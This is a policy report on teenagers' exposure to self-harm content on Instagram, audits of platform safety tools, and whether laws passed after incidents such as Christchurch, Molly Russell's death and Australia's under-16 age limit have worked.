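The changes since 2023 are less certain than they look in the table. The 2023 sample had only 100 Reels, so none of the differences in Reels is large enough to rule out chance. The share of hashtag posts that promoted self-harm fell from 13% to 5%, which is too large a drop to be chance with about 500 posts in each sample. The comparison is still rough, because Instagram had made every hashtag from the 2023 study unsearchable, so the later study could not search the same ones. Blocking those searches is also an improvement, and the charity credited Instagram for it. The charity's praise is easier to trust than its criticism because it campaigns for tougher regulation.

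The researchers also found that Instagram had begun asking users whether a video interested them. If a teenager answered yes to a video about suicidal thoughts, Instagram said it would show more like it for the next 30 days. The charity thought the company had added the question to comply with new British rules meant to let children reject such videos.

### Testing the safety tools

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), published by Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and other campaign groups, took the second approach. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested Instagram's tools with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The testers reviewed 53 safety announcements on Meta's website and tested 47 of the tools, using accounts set up as teenagers, parents and adult strangers.

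The testers rated 30 of the 47 tools red, nine yellow and eight green. All eight tools for sensitive content were red. In one test, a slightly misspelled search about self-harm led to accounts devoted to self-harm, even though Meta's AI assistant had identified on the same screen what the user was looking for. Marking graphic videos as "not interested" did not noticeably change what Instagram recommended next. Parents who supervised an account saw no sign that it had received such material.

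The ratings were strict. The testers rated a tool red if Meta had discontinued it or if a teenager could get around it in under three minutes, even by accident. They rated a tool yellow if it worked but only reduced a harm rather than preventing it. A red tool may therefore still protect the many teenagers who never try to evade it. The testers acknowledged that they did not measure how often teenagers came to harm. Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer.

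One important tool did improve during the testing. In March 2025, an adult could still message a teenager who did not follow them, although Meta had announced four years earlier that adults could not do this. By the second round of tests that summer, Meta had fixed the problem.

A larger audit, led by Laura Edelson with a team from the same two universities, followed in June 2026. The child-safety nonprofit Heat Initiative supported the work, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. Over seven months, the team tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Only 35 both worked as advertised and were easy for a child to find and use. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok.

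Of the 51 features that failed, 34 did not work or were trivially easy to bypass, nine never appeared, and eight worked but were too hard to find, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Meta replied that the team had misunderstood several features. For example, a prompt to reconsider an insulting comment is not supposed to appear when the two users follow each other. That may explain why the testers never saw it, but it also means the prompt misses bullying between classmates who follow each other.

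Meta also said that teenagers with Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content, but its statement contained no figures.

The features that worked best needed no effort from the child. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok gives American children under 13 a version with no messaging or search. Edelson concluded that safe defaults, or removing a risky feature, work better than adding warnings and settings around it. But the London School of Economics reported in 2026 that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls.

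### What teenagers report seeing

Audits with fictional accounts show what a platform can do to a teenager, but researchers have to ask real teenagers to find out how often it happens. The Molly Rose Foundation commissioned a survey of 1,825 British 13- to 17-year-olds, who answered at school in April and May 2026. In the previous week, 34% had seen what the charity calls high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on one of six platforms, according to its report *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026). The figure was 37% a year earlier, just before Britain's new online safety rules for children took effect. Different research firms ran the two surveys, so the three-point difference could easily come from how they chose the schools or asked the questions.

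Most of this content was about depression, which 26% of the teenagers had seen, while 13% had seen content about self-harm and 8% about suicide. Among those who had seen any high-risk content, 76% had seen it on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, so about 8% of everyone surveyed had seen it on Instagram. The difference is partly due to the time teenagers spend on TikTok, but a gap remained when the researchers compared people who used each app for between 30 minutes and two hours. In that group, 30% of TikTok users had seen high-risk content, whether on that app or elsewhere, compared with 13% of Instagram users.

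The 13% and the 97% can both be right, because most teenagers on Instagram see little or none of this material in a given week, while someone who lingers on it may see almost nothing else. An average across all teenagers can therefore look reassuring while a small group is still in much the same position as Molly was. In the survey, 57% of teenagers with low wellbeing had seen high-risk content, compared with 15% of those with high wellbeing. The posts may have made some teenagers unhappy, but unhappy teenagers are also more likely to look for such posts and to be shown them.

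### Altered spellings

Users had been getting around Instagram's rules on this subject for years before the 2019 ban. In February 2012 the *Huffington Post* published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that promoted extreme thinness. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced measures against content that encouraged eating disorders. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and put warnings on others.

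*#thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, examines what happened next, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users switched to misspelled versions of the blocked hashtags, and the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) adds that posts under the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

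The study shows that a list of forbidden words goes out of date quickly, but the evidence doesn't support the claim in that page's full title that banning words "makes it worse". The people who learned a new spelling were probably already the most committed, so their posts might have been darker even without a ban. A collection of posts also can't show how many people gave up when a search was blocked.

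By blocking the ordinary spellings, Instagram may also have given its most committed users a way to show they belonged. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, found that altered spellings became more frequent across two million posts, and noted that unusual language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

A decade later Instagram still had this problem. During the 2026 audit, when a test account registered to a child began typing a search about eating disorders, the app suggested deliberate misspellings that could get past its filter, which users previously had to invent themselves. Fairplay's testers thought Instagram was still relying on a narrow list of blocked terms, and pointed out that many search engines already respond to misspelled queries about self-harm with links to help. Meta's AI assistant could interpret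 such searches in 2025, so the remaining obstacle is unlikely to be technical.

Researchers have paid less attention to the 2019 ban. *Analyzing tweets before and after Meta's graphic self-harm imagery ban* (Moghimi, Keller and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone and themes of posts about suicide and self-injury over 32 weeks around the time of the ban, but the posts were on Twitter, so the study can't show whether teenagers on Instagram saw fewer images. In other researchers' interviews about the 2019 changes, users disagreed on whether the platforms' safety features worked. Some had been upset when a platform censored pictures that showed their healed scars.

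### The dispute over peer support

The day after Instagram announced its ban, Lavis and Winter (2019), in *Self-harm and social media*, warned that a "knee-jerk ban" could itself harm young people. Someone who is ashamed of hurting themselves may find it easier to talk to strangers who have done the same than to a parent or a doctor, and may lose their only support if a platform deletes the conversation. Deleting a picture of someone's scars also suggests there is something shameful about their body.

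Instagram accepted much of this. Mosseri said that the experts it consulted saw safe places to talk about self-harm as essential, and that removing every mention of it could stop friends and relatives from noticing a cry for help. Young people had told him that the same image could help them one day and distress them the next.

The case for restriction rests partly on a study by Arendt and colleagues (2019), who surveyed young adults twice and found that those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were more likely to harm themselves later, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*. The Molly Rose Foundation reports that a third of participants had carried out the same or a similar act after seeing it there. Surveying people twice helps establish which came first, but people already at risk may also see more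 of these images. A 2023 review by Susi and colleagues, which the charity also cites, found both harmful and protective effects, though mostly harmful ones. The strength of any causal link remains uncertain.

The dispute is mostly about material such as scars, recovery diaries and expressions of despair. Hardly anyone defends graphic images of fresh wounds or wants to delete every mention of self-harm. Instagram's 2019 compromise, which left milder posts up but stopped promoting them, fits the evidence fairly well. People who want support can still get it from accounts they follow, while the algorithm should no longer supply binges like Molly's. But isolated teenagers can't find a community that doesn't appear in search results. The audits suggest that Instagram removed milder posts from search much more thoroughly than from recommendations.

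### Why suicide and self-harm rates can't settle it

The ban's effect would almost certainly be too small to see in the numbers of teenagers who have died or hurt themselves since 2019, although checking those would be simpler. The Molly Rose Foundation cites research by Rodway and colleagues, who found a record of suicide-related internet use in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. The foundation calculates that this is about one death a week in England and Wales, which implies roughly 215 suicides a year in this age group.

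If Instagram played a part in a fifth of the deaths with such a record, and the ban would have prevented half of those, it would save about five lives a year. Both fractions are invented and probably generous. By the Poisson formula, chance alone would move a total of 215 up or down by 15 or more in about one year out of three. Saving five lives would matter a great deal, but nobody could detect the difference in the national figures.

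The 24% also does not show that technology contributed to these deaths, although the charity says in its summary that technology "plays a role" in them. A record that someone searched for information about suicide does not show that the search made them more likely to die. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know how many similar teenagers who survived had done the same.

Official suicide figures are slow to appear and depend on how coroners classify deaths. England and Wales count suicides by the year the death is registered, which is normally after the inquest, and Molly's inquest ended almost five years after she died. According to the Good Law Project, the coroner said it would not be safe to record her death as suicide, but Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists his report under suicide.

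Self-harm is far more common than suicide, so chance affects its rate less, but many other factors do affect it. In 2014 one in five English women aged 16 to 24 said they had harmed themselves without suicidal intent, three times the proportion in 2000. Part of that rise may predate Instagram, which launched in 2010. Surveys and hospital records also depend on people's willingness to admit to self-harm or seek treatment, so a campaign that persuades more teenagers to ask for help can raise the recorded rate. The pandemic began a year after the ban, and TikTok grew rapidly over the same period. Instagram changed its rules for everyone at once, so there was no similar group of teenagers still under the old rules for comparison.

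Meta could much more easily find out whether teenagers see harmful material less often. According to Fairplay, the company has a large survey that asks users about bad experiences on its platforms. If Meta had first moved a randomly chosen half of teenagers to Teen Accounts and given both halves the survey, it would have known within weeks whether the new accounts reduced the harmful material they saw. Fairplay has asked Meta to publish the survey's questions, methods and anonymised results.

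## What have laws passed after incidents achieved?

Laws passed after incidents have made it easier for regulators to get particular illegal posts taken down. There is much less evidence that they have made people safer. The most ambitious, Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, cut the share of children with accounts from 52% to 42% in its first few months, but four in five still used the platforms.

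A law can bind companies that ignore bad press, and a company cannot quietly drop it a year later. Critics usually complain that parliaments either rush and write bad rules or take so long that the harm has changed by the time the rules apply. Four well-documented laws differ enough in speed to allow a rough test of that complaint.

| Law | Background | From published text to passage | From passage to first duties |
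|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2019 Act on violent material | Christchurch attack | Less than a day | Two days |
| EU regulation on terrorist content | Terrorist attacks in Europe | 2 years 7 months | 13 months |
| UK Online Safety Act | Molly Russell's death, among other cases | 2 years 4 months | 18 months, or 22 for the duties to children |
| Australia's minimum age of 16 | Several teenagers' deaths and a press campaign | Eight days | One year |

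### Australia's law of April 2019

Eleven days after the Christchurch attack, Australia's prime minister met the large platforms and internet providers in Brisbane. The government introduced a bill in the Senate after 9 p.m. on 3 April, and the Senate passed it minutes later on a voice vote, according to InnovationAus' *Labor caves on social media laws*. It was one of 19 bills the Senate passed in 45 minutes that night, and the government had not yet published a draft. iTnews' *Govt expands socmed crackdown laws* reported that a new senator, Duncan Spender, interrupted to ask where the text was. The lower house passed the bill the next morning after a short debate, with an election approaching. The law took effect on 6 April.

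The Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material Act covers only recordings made by the attacker or an accomplice. The recording must show a terrorist act that causes death or serious harm, a murder or attempted murder, torture, rape or a violent kidnapping. The Act doesn't cover bystanders' videos or written manifestos.

Companies must tell the Australian Federal Police within a reasonable time about any such violence happening in Australia and accessible through their services. Failing to do so can bring a fine of up to A$888,000, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Abhorrent violent material*. Companies must also remove the recordings "expeditiously", wherever they are based. BuzzFeed reported that the maximum penalties for failing to remove them were three years in prison for an individual and 10% of annual turnover for a company. The government said this meant worldwide turnover,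 which would have put Facebook's maximum at more than US$5 billion, but the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, thought the wording unclear.

The Act does not let anyone order a company to remove a video. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can only notify the company that the material is there. The regulator stressed in its *Submission* (2021) to a parliamentary inquiry that the scheme was "not a takedown regime." If prosecutors later charge the company, the court presumes that it was reckless about the material from the time of the notice. The company can rebut this by pointing to evidence of a reasonable possibility that it was not reckless, and prosecutors must then prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

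Labor, then the main opposition party, voted for the bill but called it "poorly drafted". Its legal spokesman, Mark Dreyfus, said it would burden hundreds of smaller companies and might hamper whistle-blowers (The New Daily, 2019). The Law Council had asked for a committee to examine the bill first. A week later, Just Security's *The Consequences of Legislating Cyberlaw After Terrorist Attacks* argued that hastily drafted laws tend to create new problems and do little about the threat.

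The regulator, eSafety, has used the Act sparingly. By September 2019 it had sent five notices, mostly about livestreamed murders on fringe sites, and sites had complied with three, according to The New Daily. By October 2021 it had sent 24 notices about 15 items, most of them versions of the Christchurch video, and services had removed 13 of the 15. None of the notices went to a major platform. An official told the inquiry that when eSafety staff found such material on a large service, they phoned the company, which usually removed it within hours (ZDNet, *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*). Small services took between an hour and several weeks.

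eSafety considered the law an effective deterrent and cited the small number of notices as further evidence. That argument is weak, because a law that made no difference would also produce few notices. The regulator had better evidence from some of the services themselves, which said that the risk of prosecution was their only reason for removing the material. For a few obscure websites, then, the law probably did what Parliament wanted.

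The Act's drafting still caused problems. Since the Act began, eSafety had investigated 2,120 items that met the Act's definition, and more than 98% of them showed the sexual abuse or torture of children. An international network of hotlines already dealt with most such material, and faster than the notices could. The Act also gave eSafety no power to demand information, so when a video was on a server rented through a chain of companies, eSafety sometimes could not find out which company to name in the notice.

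### From notices to orders

Parliament fixed some of this with a broader law, the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. It lets the regulator order the removal of the worst illegal material wherever it is hosted, and companies that refuse face civil fines. Formal orders are still rare. Up to December 2025, the regulator received about 65,000 valid complaints about illegal or restricted content and issued 38 orders to online services and 36 to hosting companies (eSafety, 2026). Over the same period it made 3,590 informal requests and notifications about such content.

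Informal requests work only with companies that are willing to comply, and X has often been unwilling. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The next day eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered Meta and X to remove the video. eSafety was satisfied with Meta's response, but X only blocked the video for users in Australia, where anyone with a virtual private network could still watch it. eSafety went to court to have the video removed worldwide, but failed.

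Three months later, a British teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Shortly before he left home, he had searched X for the Sydney video. He had also collected a lot of other violent material, so removing the video might not have stopped him, but the case shows why a regulator might want a video removed in other countries as well as its own. The difficulty is that a court that lets Australia delete a video everywhere would find it hard to deny the same power to a government that wants to delete criticism.

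The next major test came on 14 December 2025, when gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The Nightly's *Australia's internet watchdog receives nearly 100 complaints about harmful content* reported that the regulator received 98 complaints about related content, only one of which concerned material that met the threshold for illegality. X again resisted an order, telling the regulator that footage of the victims was "no worse than a gore movie", according to Rintoul's *eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant told by X harrowing Bondi massacre content*.

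### Europe's one-hour rule

The European Commission proposed its regulation on terrorist content in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2021 and began applying it in June 2022. Unlike Australia's 2019 Act, it lets an authority in any member state order a company to remove a post. The company must delete the post, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. An authority that has never sent that company an order must explain the procedure 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency.

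The one-hour deadline starts when the order arrives, not when the post is uploaded, so the police still have to find the post first. They also have to handle posts more or less one at a time. Member states issued 349 orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*. Facebook alone faced 1.5 million attempts to upload the Christchurch video in one day. Only the platforms' own software can stop copies in such numbers, though removal orders can work against a website that refuses to take content down.

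Companies nearly always obey removal orders. The German federal police issued 482 orders in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Companies failed to carry out only two of the 2025 orders (0.8%), and even the messaging service Telegram complies, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in orders to companies removing more material after an ordinary request. As in Australia, the power to compel removal seems to have made ordinary requests more effective.

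The police also make mistakes. Companies or users objected to six of the 245 German orders, and all six objections succeeded. At least 2.4% of the orders were therefore wrong, and the true share could be higher, because a hosting company has little reason to spend money defending a user's post. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that when authorities and platforms moderate terrorist content, they can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers. Far-right material often gets less scrutiny, according to the agency, even though the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attackers were all from the far right.

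Despite years of negotiation, many governments were not ready for the rules. In January 2023, seven months after the rules took effect, the Commission began proceedings against 22 of the 27 member states for failing to name the authorities responsible or to meet related duties (European Commission, 2024). Use of removal orders remains uneven. Irish police issued only one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. In February 2026 the Commission said it would finish evaluating the regulation and revise it (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, 2026). The number of orders does not measure how much terrorist material Europeans still see.

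### The UK Online Safety Act

Molly Russell's father, Ian, spent years campaigning for a British online safety law. The government set out its plans in April 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in September 2023, under the fourth prime minister to handle it. The inquest into Molly's death took place while the bill was before Parliament, so legislators had far better evidence than Instagram did when it rewrote its rules in 2019.

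The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks rather than wait for orders about individual posts. Since March 2025 they have had to assess how likely British users are to encounter illegal content, take steps to reduce that risk, and remove the content once they know of it. The duties to protect children followed in July 2025, more than seven and a half years after Molly died, as SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025) noted. These duties cover recommendation algorithms as well as individual posts. Services must keep material that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children, which addresses what the coroner criticised much more directly than a ban on graphic images does.

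Because preparation took so long, the Act's main duties did not yet apply in July 2024, ten months after Parliament had passed it. After the Southport murders that month, false rumours about the killer's identity spread online and helped to set off riots across England. In June 2025 Ofcom, the regulator, proposed that some services prepare a plan for handling such a crisis and review afterwards how well it worked. The proposal resembles the protocol that the industry body GIFCT adopted after Christchurch, but a rumour is harder to deal with than an attack video because users can repeat it in many different words, and in the first hours a platform may not know that it is false.

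Ofcom has been fairly active. By October 2025 it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). A year later its investigations had covered more than 100 services and it had imposed more than £6 million in fines, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. That is a small total across all companies, given that the Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In June 2026 Ofcom declined to say how much of its fines it had collected. Ofcom (2026) counted nine fined companies that were based abroad or gave no location, and it may struggle to collect from them.

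Ofcom's choice of targets gives some indication of what enforcement can achieve. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes a run of penalties against pornography companies that did not check users' ages, including £1.35 million against 8579 LLC. Ofcom also fined 4chan, the message board where the Buffalo attacker first saw the Christchurch video, £20,000 after it failed to engage with the regulator. It is easy to prove that a site has no age check, but much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm shows too many bleak videos to an unhappy 14-year-old, which was the problem in Molly's case.

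One concrete gain appears to be that several file-sharing services began using automated tools to detect images of child sexual abuse after Ofcom intervened. Much of the Buffalo footage also spread on small file-sharing sites, which GIFCT's database did not cover, and a site that has installed matching software for one kind of image can more easily use it for another. Other services have responded by blocking British users altogether, which removes both the risk to those users and their access to the service.

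The best available evidence on teenagers is the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, which found that what they saw changed little between the months before the children's duties began and the following spring. If the Act had sharply reduced what teenagers see on the big platforms, the survey should have detected it.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's age limit grew out of several events rather than a single incident. In 2024 parents whose children had killed themselves after bullying or sexual blackmail online told their stories to journalists and politicians, and News Corp's newspapers ran a "Let Them Be Kids" campaign. South Australia's premier took up the idea of an age limit after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones for a decline in teenagers' mental health. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that governments tend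 to act after several similar events rather than one.

Australia's national government introduced its bill on a minimum age for social media on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment, and Parliament passed the bill on 29 November. The law gave companies a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people who are not logged in.

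Meta said it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the first year of Australia's age limit, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, and about half of them had an account on any restricted platform before the limit began, according to the regulator's survey, which suggests that around a million children had accounts. Meta alone removed about 1.5 times that many accounts. Some children must have had several accounts or opened new ones that Meta then removed, and some of the accounts may have been dormant or belonged to older people. The figure is evidence that Meta acted, but like other counts of removals, it doesn't measure how many children left.

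The regulator's survey is more informative. Children aged 10 to 15 answered questions about the previous four weeks, first in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026.

| Share of 10- to 15-year-olds who | Before the limit | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

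The second sample had 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. A fall of ten percentage points is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, and the four-point fall in use probably is too. The Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that reductions in accounts on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok were statistically significant. So the law had an effect. About one in five account holders no longer had an account, but most of the rest had kept their old accounts or opened new ones. The regulator blamed the platforms for not checking ages effectively, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

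The survey may overstate even this modest fall, because some children may have hidden use that the law had just forbidden, even though they faced no penalty. The limit also applied across Australia at once, so the survey has no comparison group. According to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, a separate university study in June found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, many through their own accounts and others through shared or alternative ones.

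A child who gets around the age limit may lose protections she had before. A 14-year-old who now tells Instagram she is 19 gets an adult's settings instead of a Teen Account, unless Meta notices. The surveys so far do not show how many children have done this.

There is little sign yet that children have moved elsewhere in large numbers. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported that the regulator found no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots. Nearly 22% of children used Pinterest, which the age limit does not cover and which was one of the two sites the coroner examined most closely in Molly Russell's case. Any such shift would be hard to detect at this stage, since most children have not left the restricted platforms.

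The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is partly fair, since plenty of teenagers drink and few people conclude that the age limit on alcohol is useless. A survey after three months is also an unfair test, because it mostly measures whether 14- and 15-year-olds will give up accounts they already have. Children who were nine or ten when the limit began may be easier to keep off, especially if their friends have no accounts either. But the drinking age is enforced more strictly. A shop that sold alcohol to four in five of the children who came in would lose its licence, whereas no platform had paid a fine by the time the survey came out.

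The government has responded by threatening larger penalties. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million when the limit began. In June 2026 ministers introduced a bill to double it and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and the regulator was using its new powers to prepare a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Opponents of the limit had court hearings due in November.

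None of these figures measure children's physical and mental health, which the law was meant to protect. The regulator's study will follow children for longer and may eventually provide some evidence on this. But if one account holder in five has left, even a large benefit to those children would be hard to detect in an average for the whole age group.

### American juries

Individual cases can also put pressure on companies without a new law. Lawyers for injured American children have challenged the design of the products, including endless scrolling and recommendations, instead of users' posts to get around platforms' immunity under Section 230.

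Two juries accepted versions of this argument in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case where the state accused it of misleading the public about how safe its services were for children. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube rejected the Los Angeles verdict, and higher courts can reduce or overturn such awards long afterwards.

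An award of $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were waiting, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. A company can reduce that risk by changing its product, so the verdicts give Meta a financial reason to improve its defaults, which an outcry alone does not. But an award of damages does not specify what to change, and a jury decides only whether a product harmed one person. Like Molly Russell's coroner, a jury cannot determine how many others the same feature has harmed or whether a different design would help them.

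### Does a slower law work better?

These four laws do not show that fast legislation works worse. The 2019 Act dealt with only a few videos, but it got most of them removed. The age limit, which Parliament debated for eight days, measurably changed children's behaviour within months. The two slower laws have better procedures, but nobody has shown that they made a comparable difference to what Europeans see online or what British teenagers see on Instagram.

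The laws passed quickly needed more fixing. Australia had to supplement its 2019 Act with proper removal powers within three years, and it began strengthening enforcement of the age limit just six months after the limit took effect. Longer scrutiny might have caught both problems, since a regulator's inability to demand documents is an obvious weakness. But the EU is also revising its regulation, after most member states initially missed their obligations.

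Four laws are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two come from the same country, the four have different aims, and the age limit is hard to classify because Parliament passed it in days but then delayed it for a year. This combination has some merit, because a legislature can use public attention to pass a law, as long as someone uses the delay to work out how to enforce it.

Reviewing a law later can make up for haste only if attention lasts. A parliamentary committee examined Australia's 2019 Act and, in December 2021, recommended a regular forum with the industry. When the Australian Government (2026) replied in May 2026, it said a substantive response was "no longer appropriate" because so much time had passed.

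## When does the response do more harm than good?

Overreaction is a more serious charge than ineffectiveness, since a law that achieves little may still be harmless. A response is an overreaction if its burdens outweigh the harm it prevents, or if a less burdensome measure would have worked as well. Evidence can support or refute the charge when it is defined this way. How frightened people were doesn't matter, because legislators can pass sensible or wasteful rules whether or not they are panicking.

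By this definition, the 2019 Momo scare was clearly an overreaction, because the danger did not exist. FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law against sex trafficking, probably was one too, although the danger was real. Platforms that removed videos of war crimes left investigators without evidence when they could have kept copies for them. Facebook's removal of news photos of the Christchurch attack is harder to judge.

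Judging whether a response does more harm than good requires comparing unlike things, such as sex workers' incomes and children's safety, and people will weigh these differently. The comparison is much easier when a measure has prevented no harm, because then any harm it causes is too much.

### How fear gets ahead of the evidence

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread a belief through a whole society. A striking event leads some people to voice a fear. Others who know little about the subject adopt the fear because so many people seem to share it, while those who doubt it keep quiet or pretend to agree to avoid disapproval. All this talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it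 seems more likely and people talk about it more. Activists, companies and politicians can start the process deliberately.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. The federal environmental agency had found that the contamination was not a threat, but a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that reached national television. Anyone who questioned the alarming health studies risked fierce criticism. The government relocated more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites. By 1994 the government had spent or committed $13.6 billion on this work. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

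Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the old chemical dump at Love Canal was a significant risk to anyone. They did not show that it was safe, and a school stood on it. They also admitted in a footnote that their own vivid examples exploited readers' tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, the same mental shortcut their paper describes.

Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. A very cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, even though the average loss is only 90 cents. But if they would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of that loss, they are ignoring a hundredfold difference in risk. Sunstein cites experiments with electric shocks and with arsenic in drinking water.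 When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic causes, people offered about the same amount to remove the risk even when it varied tenfold.

An availability cascade makes people think a danger is common, while probability neglect keeps them from considering how common it is. Either way, voters may demand a law against something very unlikely to happen to them.

### The Momo challenge

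In late February 2019, parents heard that a bulging-eyed character called Momo was appearing in WhatsApp messages and children's YouTube videos, telling children to kill themselves. Tes reported that the Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, knew of nobody who had received such a message or harmed themselves because of one. YouTube said it had seen no evidence of such videos on its site. PolitiFact (2019) gave the rumour its lowest truth rating.

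The Momo story had already circulated in 2018, when police in Colombia said they suspected a link to several teenagers' suicides. They never released any evidence, according to DFRLab's *Momo's Back*, which found that media outlets and celebrities, not new videos, drove the revival in 2019. A *Guardian* journalist quoted in The Week's *Momo challenge* described how news coverage then led schools and police to issue warnings, which journalists reported in turn. Within a day, the news stories had been shared hundreds of thousands of times on Facebook.

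This is close to a textbook cascade. Parents could not check the claim themselves, so they relied on schools and the police, who seemed to believe it. Head teachers with doubts had little reason to stay silent, because a child might really be in danger and they risked nothing by passing on a warning. Molly Russell's death had been in the British news weeks earlier, which may have made the story easier to believe.

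The warnings about the "Momo challenge" could not protect anyone because the threat did not exist, so they were an overreaction if they did even a little harm. They may have done more. The Irish Times' *Viral 'Momo challenge' is a malicious hoax, say charities* reported that the Samaritans and the children's charity NSPCC thought the hysteria could lead vulnerable people to think about self-harm. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

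The scare also drew attention away from a real problem. The New Daily's *Momo challenge* (2019) described how children searching YouTube for characters such as Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* could find videos of bizarre acts, including suicide and self-harm. A warning about those videos would have been useful.

### FOSTA-SESTA

FOSTA-SESTA responded to a real danger. By 2015 Backpage, a classified advertising site, was the largest online marketplace for commercial sex in the United States, with annual revenue of $135 million. A Senate investigation reported in 2017 that Backpage had knowingly carried advertisements for victims of sex trafficking, which American law defines as commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18. Backpage had also deleted words such as "lolita" from advertisements before publishing them, which helped hide the ages of the people advertised.

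Congress passed the law on 21 March 2018. It removed Section 230 immunity from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the owner recklessly disregards the site's contribution to trafficking.

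Two days after the vote, Craigslist closed the personals section of its American site. The Justice Department seized Backpage, the most notorious site, on 6 April, five days before the law took effect. Prosecutors had indicted its founders under existing law for money laundering, a federal charge that Section 230 does not block.

Prosecutors have hardly needed the law since. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case for the aggravated offence and no victim had won damages under the same provision. From 2014 to 2020 prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such sites, mainly using laws against racketeering and money laundering. These figures leave out state prosecutions and any lawsuits that relied only on the change to Section 230. The GAO official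 in charge of the report told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years.

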